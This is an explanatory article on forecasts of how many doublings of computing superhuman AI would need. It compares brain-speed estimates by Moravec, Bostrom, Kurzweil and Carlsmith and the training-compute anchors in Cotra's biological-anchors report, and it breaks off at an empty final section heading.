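# How many doublings of computing would superhuman intelligence take? Estimates from about 20 to 100

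## What a count of doublings measures

Superhuman machine intelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Forecasts of it often start from computing power, partly because computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades and partly because intelligence is hard to quantify. Some forecasters express the result as a count of doublings, the number of times today's computing would have to double before a superhuman system became possible. The counts run from about 20 to about 100. This range spans separate estimates that start from different machines and often count different things, and no single study appears to have derived it.

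A hundred doublings is only five times as many as twenty, but it stands for about 10^24 times as much computing. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 2^20, or about 1.05 million, while a hundred multiply it by 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. The difference is this large because each doubling adds as much as the total before it. In *What Next?* (1999), the text of his Turing Award lecture, Jim Gray applied this to an industry that doubles every 18 months, which will build as much new processing power in the next 18 months as it has built in its whole history.

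### From a ratio to a count

To make a count, one needs two numbers in the same unit: the computing that the target needs, and the computing available at the start. Then

doublings = log2(needed / available)

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings needed to reach it. It equals the base-10 logarithm multiplied by about 3.32, because one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) is about 3.32 doublings.

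In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second and estimated that human-level intelligence probably needs between 10^14 and 10^17. The lower estimate is about 67 times the supercomputer's speed, and the upper is about 66,700 times. Since 2^6 is 64 and 2^16 is 65,536, Bostrom's figures imply between about 6 and 16 doublings of supercomputer speed, counting from December 1997.

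His two targets differ by a factor of 1,000, but their counts differ by only ten. This is the main advantage of counting doublings, because nobody knows the inputs well and a factor-of-two error in either one changes the count by only one.

| Doublings | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 6.0 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 9.9 |
| 50 | about 1.13 × 10^15 | 15.1 |
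| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | 30.1 |

### Moore's law

The row for 33 doublings is an estimate of how much computing power has already grown. Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles at a regular interval, but many writers use the name more loosely for a regular doubling of computing power. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post by the computer scientist Ed Felten for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses it in the looser sense. Felten assumed a doubling every 18 months for roughly fifty years, which makes 33 doublings and roughly ten-billion-fold growth. By that count, the computer industry has already achieved more than 20 doublings, and 100 would be about three times its total.

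Moore's law is only approximate. According to Bostrom, Moore noted in 1965 that circuit density was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also uses the two-year figure, credits the law with predicting transistor counts reasonably well since 1975, and gives 19 months as the doubling time for computations per joule of energy. Over fifty years, doubling every 18 months gives 33 doublings and doubling every 24 months gives 25, a difference of roughly 300-fold in the final machine's computing power.

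A count of doublings also depends on what is doubling. Moore wrote about the number of transistors in a given area. For decades the choice of measure hardly mattered, since denser chips were also faster. But engineers can find other ways to raise computing power, and transistor density and computing power may then grow at different rates. Bostrom proposed restating Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

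An S-curve is growth that starts almost exponentially, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology follows such a curve, while a succession of technologies keeps overall growth exponential.

### Four things that can double

"Computing" in these forecasts can mean at least four quantities, and a count in one of them does not carry over to the others.

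Computing speed, the measure used in the worked example above, is the number of operations a machine performs each second. Its weakness is that a buyer can raise it with money alone. Bostrom pointed out that one could double the number of chips in the box, and he mentioned a machine of 3 × 10^12 operations a second that the US government had ordered for $94 million. That is one doubling from the best machine of December 1997, and it requires no advance in technology.

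Price-performance removes this effect by dividing speed by cost. Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) uses calculations per second per $1,000. Gray multiplied operations per second by the bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the system for three years. In the historical data, he found that this measure doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom argued that guesses about when superintelligence will come should depend on how much computing a sum such as $100 million buys, rather than on how fast an individual processor runs.

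Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A machine that runs twice as long at the same speed delivers twice the training compute. FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a measure of speed, and confusing the two makes a count wrong. A developer can increase training compute by buying more chips and running them longer, without waiting for better ones. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites a finding by Sevilla and Roldan that the training compute of leading systems doubled every six months over the preceding decade. At that pace, 20 doublings, the low end of the range, take ten years. They take forty years at the pace Moore gave for Moore's law in 1975, one doubling every two years.

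Effective compute also includes software. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, relative to those of a stated year. The researcher Tom Davidson uses the "2020-FLOP" as his unit, and in his model, which *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises, better software yields more 2020-FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 times the training compute of a 2020 system, and its new algorithms need only an eighth of the operations to get the same result. Effective compute has then risen 8,000-fold. Because multiplying the two gains adds their doublings, this is about 13 doublings, ten from hardware and three from software.

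This last unit can grow even when the hardware stays the same. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and concludes that they could perhaps produce dramatically more advanced successors within months, even with fixed computing power. A forecaster who counted only chips would record no doublings over those months. Combining hardware and software in one figure is not new. Gray attributed the yearly doubling of performance in his day to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. At that rate, hardware alone would have supplied about two-thirds of a doubling a year.

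### Why the starting point matters

Even with the unit settled, a count depends on the starting machine. Gray put the brain at about 100 trillion operations a second, which he said was about thirty times more than the biggest computers of 1999 and a million times more than a personal computer. Counting from June 1999, those ratios work out to about 5 doublings of operations per second from the supercomputer and about 20 from the personal computer.

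A count of doublings also becomes outdated as computers improve. Bostrom's upper target was 16 doublings away in December 1997. He recorded in another postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005. That was a gain of 7.4 doublings, which left 8.6 to the upper target and passed the lower one (arithmetic). Repeating the old figure then would have overstated the remaining distance by a factor of about 170.

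The same postscript also shows the target rising. A new project called Blue Brain planned to simulate brain tissue in much finer detail, which for a whole brain would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. That is 16.2 doublings from Blue Gene/L (arithmetic). After eight years of rapid growth in computing, a forecaster who accepted this target would have had about as many doublings left as Bostrom did at the start. Something similar had happened again by 2020. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) starts from Summit, a supercomputer that could reach 10^17 operations a second, exactly Bostrom's upper target. Yet its median estimate, based on a measure the paper calls crude, puts machine intelligence two further orders of magnitude below human intelligence, which is 6.6 doublings from Summit (arithmetic).

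In recent forecasts, too, the count depends on the starting point. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates a trend in the abilities of AI models to 2030, when it projects systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. That works out to 12.3 doublings from GPT-4 or 7.6 from GPT-5. These are doublings of capability, a fifth quantity, and should not be added to doublings of computing. The paper also cautions that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

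A statement that superhuman intelligence is "20 doublings away" therefore cannot be checked unless it also gives a unit and a start date. Readers need the unit to know what to measure, and the start date to know how many of the doublings have already happened.

### What counts as reaching the target

Most of the figures so far concern human-level AI, a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superhuman intelligence is a further step. The classic definition comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Felten quotes in his post for Princeton CITP. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones.

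Bostrom's definition is slightly looser. He requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter" than the most capable people in nearly every field, and he counts social skills and general wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. He leaves open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are much worse than a human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. A system that has mastered only one game meets neither definition. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) made this point in *Can Intelligence Explode?* using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else.

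Neither definition mentions an amount of computing, so any count of doublings has to assume how many operations "much smarter" requires. That assumption is the weakest part of the count, because intelligence and computing may be only loosely related. Hutter argued that faster hardware does not necessarily bring more intelligence, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Felten observed, in a second post for Princeton CITP, that the ratings of chess programs climbed in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while the computing they used grew exponentially. By Gray's figures, the supercomputers of 1999 were within a factor of thirty of the brain, but he still saw no prospect of their software passing for human within ten years. He concluded that something very fundamental was missing.

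### The two ends of the range

Counts that start from a supercomputer and stop at one human brain are mostly below 20, like the 5, 6 to 16, and 6.6 above. A count can easily reach 20 by starting from an ordinary personal computer, as in Gray's comparison, or by adding a margin for going beyond human level. Bostrom thought that "a few more doublings" of hardware speed after human level would give what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. Adding four doublings to his upper count of 16 gives a total of 20, counted from December 1997.

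The figure of 100 doublings is easier to find as a forecast of computing's growth than as an estimate of what superhuman intelligence requires. Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Communications of the ACM*, report a projection that computing will go on doubling for another 100 years by jumping to a new technology every couple of decades. At one doubling every one to two years, that comes to between 50 and 100 doublings (arithmetic). A hundred doublings from the personal computer of 1999 would give a machine that performs about 10^38 operations a second, some 10^24 times what Gray allowed for a brain (arithmetic). None of the brain figures above comes near that, so anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence needs 100 doublings must have in mind a target that takes far more computing, or a very large margin beyond human level.

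## Setting the target by the speed of a brain

The oldest way to set the target is to use the human brain, the only system known to have human-level intelligence. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then counts the doublings it would take to reach that speed from a computer of the day. Forecasters call a known quantity used this way an anchor. Nobody can measure a brain's speed directly, so the estimates start from something smaller and scale up.

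### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because scientists understand it fairly well and because robot vision programs do similar work. A human retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each of these detections. Matching the retina therefore takes

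1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 updates a second = 10^9 instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) in the unit of the time. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec gave no independent evidence for that fraction, so the agreement is only weak support for his estimate.

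The weakest step is the multiplication by volume. Anders Sandberg, who reviewed the essay, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would lower the target by 3 to 7 doublings, although Sandberg wrote, apparently by mistake, that it would raise it. He separately estimated 10^16 operations a second from the number of signals passing between small columns of cells in the cortex, which is 6.6 doublings above Moravec's estimate. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, since evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might be untypical, but could not say in which direction. It has to be thin and transparent, which could have made it unusually efficient or held it back.

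### Which computer to start from

Moravec's essay gives speeds for several machines, from which we can calculate how many doublings each was short of 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. The best supercomputers of 1998 managed "a few million MIPS". If that means 3 million, they were 5 doublings short. Deep Blue without its chess chips ran at 1,000 MIPS, 17 doublings short. Moravec also puts the retina at 1,000 MIPS, so this count is the brain's size relative to the retina, expressed in doublings. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on 500 MIPS, 18 doublings short. A $1,000 personal computer in 1997 supplied 119 MIPS, 20 doublings short.

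Moravec thought the doublings should be counted from a cheap machine. He saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less, and he expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In a reply to a critic, he gave a rounded version of the same count, starting from a 100 MIPS workstation, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every year, and reaching full human performance in year 20.

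### Counting signals between neurons

The other common method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. Bostrom got his upper figure this way. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5 × 10^3 synapses (connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17.

This assumes that a computer has to simulate every neuron separately. Bostrom thought that the true requirement could not be much higher but might be far lower, because the brain appears to be highly redundant, with large groups of neurons firing together so that their signal stands out from the noise. If programmers could replace each group of a thousand neurons with a shortcut that does the same job, the requirement would drop to about 10^14, which is Moravec's figure. Knowing which details of the brain can be left out would therefore save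 the ten doublings between the two ends of Bostrom's range. In 2005 Bostrom added that an estimate based on early auditory processing had also come out at 10^14.

Kurzweil's figures in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* differ for the same reason. He estimated that a functional simulation of every brain region would take 10^16 calculations a second. Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of each neuron and connection would take about 1,000 calculations for every signal, which raises the total to 10^19, ten doublings more.

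The most thorough review of such estimates is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, found that the estimates based on signals through synapses ran from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mostly because they assumed different numbers of synapses and different firing rates. They share one method, so an error in it would affect them all, and their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He also thought that many of them assume too high a firing rate. For example, Bostrom used 100 signals a second, while an estimate from 1989 used 10, and that difference alone adds 3.3 doublings.

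Carlsmith judged it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations a second would be enough, partly because several experts were sympathetic to such figures, though others were sceptical. He also found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, because the rest of the brain may work differently and because some newer deep neural network models of retinal neurons imply higher figures than Moravec's.

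Carlsmith used physics to put an upper limit on the estimate. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase only so many bits each second. He cited a calculation by Sandberg that puts the limit at about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second, but he did not consider the argument conclusive. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

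An amount of computing can be enough without being necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge with only an old bridge to study. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

He also named two computers of 2020 for comparison. Nvidia's V100 chip ran at about 10^14 operations a second and cost about $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 and cost about $1 billion. Calculating from these figures, the V100 was 3.3 doublings short of 10^15 and 23 short of 10^21. Fugaku was already 8.6 doublings past 10^15 and 11 short of 10^21.

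Counts near 100 appear only when the forecaster demands much more biological detail. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom, in a 2008 study of brain emulation, estimated the computing needed at different levels of detail. Their figures run from 10^15 operations a second for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. The higher figure, for copying just one brain molecule by molecule, is 93 doublings above the lower one and 96 from a single V100 (arithmetic). They also informally polled a workshop, where the consensus was that a working emulation would need between 10^18 and 10^25, or 13 to 37 doublings from the V100. Carlsmith's impression was that all of these estimates were very rough.

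### One brain or ten billion

Kurzweil's second target was the combined computing of all human brains. He rounded the population up to ten billion and multiplied it by 10^16 calculations a second per brain, which gives 10^26. Multiplying by ten billion adds 33.2 doublings, more than it takes to get from a 1997 personal computer to Moravec's estimate for one brain.

His own starting point comes from a curve that he fitted to twentieth-century computers, where S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys:

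log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00

For 2005, the year he published it, the curve gives about 4.9 × 10^10. The fastest supercomputer that October, Blue Gene/L, ran at 2.6 × 10^14. The table shows the number of doublings from each figure to Kurzweil's three targets (arithmetic).

| Target | Operations a second | From $1,000 of computing, 2005 | From Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
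| One brain, functional simulation | 10^16 | 18 | 5 |
| One brain, detailed simulation | 10^19 | 28 | 15 |
| All human brains | 10^26 | 51 | 38 |

One author's targets, counted from the same year, require between 5 and 51 doublings. Starting from the cheap machine adds 12, and raising the target from one brain to all of them adds 33.

The two targets also serve different purposes. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes even the scientific community, so a computer with the raw speed of ten billion brains might not qualify either. A superintelligent computer might also need only a tiny fraction of that speed. Kurzweil was interested in when machines would transform society, and the total amount of computing matters more for that.

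Kurzweil's last threshold was higher than 10^26. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 for the singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. He expected that in the early 2030s the world would produce as much new computing each year as all living human brains contain. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's production would be a billion times greater, which is another 30 doublings. AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold excess should change everything when parity had not. It suggested that the figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

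### Brains and the computers of 2026

These targets are now old enough to compare with real machines. LineShine in Shenzhen was the fastest supercomputer in June 2026, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers twice a year. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that it was still first in November. The last column shows the calculated number of doublings between LineShine and each target.

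| Target | Operations a second | Fastest supercomputer passed it | LineShine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Bostrom's lower figure | 10^14 | by 2005 | 14 above |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2008 | 11 above |
| Kurzweil, one brain | 10^16 | 2011 | 8 above |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10^17 | 2018 | 4 above |
| Kurzweil, one brain in detail | 10^19 | not yet | 2 below |
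| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | not yet | 9 below |
| Kurzweil, all brains | 10^26 | not yet | 25 below |

Bostrom's forecasts of supercomputer speed were good. He expected the fastest machine to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and it reached both on time.

Kurzweil's forecast of what $1,000 would buy did worse. His curve gives 1.1 × 10^15 calculations a second for 2020. Carlsmith's price for a V100 works out at about 10^13 for each $1,000, which is nearly 7 doublings lower and covers only the chip (arithmetic). Bigger budgets help explain why supercomputers still kept to schedule. Fugaku cost $1 billion including development, about ten times as much as the $94 million machine Bostrom mentioned in 1998, so the extra money alone could account for about three doublings. A forecaster who counts from a supercomputer includes doublings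 that came from spending without noticing.

The largest AI data centres are much faster than LineShine, at least on paper. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which the two largest sites together have the computing power of about 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips, so the larger must have at least half of that. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, which is about the speed that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough for a brain. The larger site would reach at least 10^21, the level he thought a brain was unlikely to exceed. By Kurzweil's measure, that is about 100,000 brains, but still some 17 doublings short of all human brains combined. The 96 sites that Epoch tracks add up to 15.8 million H100s, which leaves about 13 doublings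 (arithmetic).

This comparison somewhat overstates the data centres' speed relative to LineShine's, because LineShine's score is a sustained speed in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100 figure is a theoretical peak at lower precision. According to Tom's Hardware, LineShine runs 3.6 times faster in mixed precision, a gain of nearly two doublings. Nobody knows what precision a computer would need to do the work of a brain.

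Passing these estimates did not by itself produce human-level AI. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, Bostrom noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. He found much the same in March 2008, when he also put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, although his paper had outlined a case for it. By 2020 Fugaku was faster than Carlsmith's whole plausible range, but Carlsmith warned that this did not mean machines would match the brain anytime soon. A computer also can't use much of its speed without enough memory and a fast enough connection to it.

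The test is not entirely fair to Moravec, though. He had predicted that supercomputers would reach the brain's speed first and that their owners would use them for other things. He forecast that home computers would reach 10^14 before 2030. The V100 already had that speed in 2020, at ten times the price in his forecast.

### The software objection

The usual explanation for the gap between speed and intelligence is software. Włodzisław Duch, another of Moravec's reviewers, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would perform per second, but that little came of it. He wrote that an intelligent machine needs the right structure as well as speed.

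The economist Robin Hanson sharpened the objection. Moravec had argued that AI improves at the pace of the computers its researchers use, citing chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they considered them limited by computing speed. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to solve those. If Hanson was right, Moravec had taken his evidence from the areas most favourable to his claim.

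Moravec answered with the history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper and cheaper machines. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, all of which AI programs missed. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and within a few years computers were reading text, recognising speech and driving cars across the country. This is good evidence that too little computing can hold AI back, but it does not show that computing alone is sufficient.

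Moravec conceded some of this. Hanson had asked whether, if computing power sets the pace, it would be better to fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on computers. In Moravec's simple model, 1,000 researchers achieve human-level AI in year 20. Firing seven-eighths of them gives each of the rest eight times the computing, or three more doublings, and brings the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten brings it to year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. The model depends on someone doing this work, which a count of hardware doublings leaves out.

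Bostrom suggested that programmers could copy the way the brain learns instead of writing intelligence by hand. He argued that the cortex is largely general-purpose. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If he was right, a few learning rules, perhaps only two or three, might be enough, given a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would know the basic principles within about fifteen years, by 2012.

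Neuroscience did not keep to that schedule. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power can hardly be the reason. Even at Bostrom's upper figure of a million operations a second for each neuron, simulating all 302 would take only about 3 × 10^8 operations a second. A personal computer in Moravec's data for 1997 was already that fast.

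The broader idea has held up better, because much of the progress in AI since then has come from applying general learning rules to large amounts of data. But the main rule has been backpropagation, which adjusts the connections in an artificial network to reduce its errors. Bostrom had thought backpropagation scaled poorly and was unlike anything in the brain.

Kurzweil also called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He argued that it would arrive in time because brain scanning was growing exponentially too, with its resolution and the size of its databases doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objected that he never compared this growth with the growth of hardware or worked out how many years it would take. Scanning resolution is a different quantity from computing, and nobody knows how many times it would have to double for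 anyone to understand a brain.

Carlsmith pointed out that machine learning makes part of the software problem measurable. Training uses computing and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, and it takes far more computing than running the finished system. He gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train. Training it therefore took a billion times as much computing as labeling one picture, which is about 30 doublings. An estimate of the brain's speed doesn't include this extra computing for training.

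## Setting the target by the computing needed for training

Forecasters began to set the target by the amount of computing needed for training instead of by a machine's speed. Today's AI systems get nearly all their abilities from training, in which a computer works through vast numbers of examples and adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Even a developer with a machine as fast as the brain must first train a model to run on it.

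*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known estimate of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, who like Carlsmith was writing for Open Philanthropy, used his work on the brain's speed. "TAI" is transformative AI, by which she meant a system that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Such a system would either do a wide range of human jobs or automate the hardest parts of science and engineering. That is closer to human-level AI than to superhuman intelligence, so any extra computing needed for superhuman intelligence must be added to her figures.

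Nobody knows how much computing it takes to train such a system, so Cotra set out six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. She gave each one a wide range of possible values and a probability of being right. The figures are estimates of the computing a training run would have needed in 2020, with algorithms that researchers had then or could have designed within a few years.

### A human lifetime

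The hypothesis that requires the least computing is that training a model takes about as much as the brain does while a person grows up. Cotra put the brain at 10^15 operations a second and allowed 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is within two doublings of that total.

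Cotra thought 10^24 was too low, because AI models learn much less from each example than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had about 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also be born with some knowledge that a model has to learn, such as a rough sense of how objects behave. She raised the median a thousandfold to 10^27, a step she called somewhat arbitrary.

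Cotra then ruled out the lowest values. AlphaStar's training run, the largest of 2019, cost only about $1 million, so if a few hundred times as much computing could transform the economy, some company would probably have bought it. This adjustment moved the median to about 10^28 FLOP. She gave this hypothesis a weight of 5%.

### Neural networks with short, medium and long horizons

Cotra put most of her weight on three hypotheses that extrapolate from existing neural networks. They share a formula:

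training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the amount of thinking a model does in what would be one second for a person. Cotra's central estimate was that a model would use 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected AI designs to be somewhat less efficient. Such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. From earlier experiments, she estimated that the number of data points needed for training grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.

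The middle term is the effective horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. The answer comes almost at once if the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it might take years if the task is running a company.

Cotra's example was a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour, a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain (10^11 FLOP per subjective second), and 3 billion parameters. Under the formula, training would take about 65 billion one-hour practice sessions, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic), which she priced at $200 million. That cost could explain why nobody had built such a model by 2020.

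Her three versions differ only in the horizon. The median horizon is 32 seconds in the short version, about nine hours in the medium one, and about a year in the long one. Each step makes the horizon roughly 1,000 times longer, which by itself adds ten doublings.

The case for a long horizon starts from Cotra's view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She thought nobody was likely to write a learning method that good by hand, so developers would have to train models to learn, as evolution had done with animals. Evolution selected for the ability to learn only through its effect on survival and reproduction, which took months or years to show.

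But developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. People can reward a model for a sensible step without waiting for the outcome. Developers can sometimes break a long problem into short steps, and skills learned on small problems may carry over to larger ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played strongly with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty.

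The medians were 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long. Cotra gave them weights of 20%, 30% and 15%. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default and thought there was about an 80% chance that this amount or less would be enough.

### The genome

The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, enough to build a brain that can learn. In the genome hypothesis, the model runs at the same speed as before but has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. Training still has a long horizon, averaging about five years. The median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about 15 doublings below the median for the long-horizon network, because a model with fewer parameters needs far fewer data points.

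Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, whereas this one would have to perform millions. She also cited indirect evidence from mice, which have about as much DNA as people. By the same reasoning, a model that learns video games quickly should have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but researchers had tried and failed to build one. She found the hypothesis more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon, and gave it 10%.

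### Evolution

The most expensive hypothesis assumes that developers would have to match the computing done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra estimated that these animals lived about 10^16 seconds ago. For most of that time the typical ancestor was probably tiny, so she used nematode worms as a stand-in, with 10^21 alive at any moment and each performing 10^4 operations a second. The total is

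10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP a second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, gives this anchor as 10^45, but her own calculation comes to 10^41.

Developers could surely search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Populations grow as large as their habitat allows, which is wasteful for such a search, and survival depends so much on luck that it is a poor test of ability. Cotra still did not lower her estimate, partly because she might have missed other computing that would be needed. Some critics think she did miss some, because her total covers the animals' neurons but not their environment, which a simulation would also have to include. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* reviews such criticisms and how far each would change the estimate.

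Cotra gave a weight of 10% to the evolution hypothesis and the last 10% to the possibility that even this much computing would not be enough with the algorithms of 2020. She thought someone could defend 25% for that possibility, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

### The counts from GPT-3 and Grok 4

To turn these medians into doublings, we need a starting model, and GPT-3 is the natural choice for 2020. One of the largest published estimates of training compute for a single model since then is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers rarely disclose these totals, and newer models have probably used more. We calculated the doublings in the last two columns ourselves.

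| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight | Doublings from GPT-3, 2020 | Doublings from Grok 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 15 | 4 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 20% | 25 | 14 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 33 | 23 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 37 | 26 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 15% | 48 | 38 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 58 | 48 |
| None of these | higher | 10% | over 58 | over 48 |

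Cotra puts 35% of the weight on the hypotheses below the medium-horizon network and 35% on everything above it, so the middle of her estimate is somewhere near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or about 37 doublings from GPT-3.

No estimate in the table comes close to 100 doublings. A hundred doublings from GPT-3 would be about 4 × 10^53 FLOP, about four trillion times the computing that Cotra attributes to all of animal evolution. Twenty doublings would be about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, between the estimates for the human lifetime and the short-horizon network.

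The last column overstates the distance left, because the targets are based on 2020 algorithms and Grok 4 used better ones. Training compute rose by 10.7 doublings between the two models, but effective compute rose by more. Alexander cites data from Epoch AI in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Over five years that would add nearly 8 doublings, which would put the evolution anchor about 40 doublings from Grok 4 and the short-horizon network about 6. These corrections are rough, since an algorithm that saves computing on current tasks may not save as much when training a transformative model.

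### Later changes to the target

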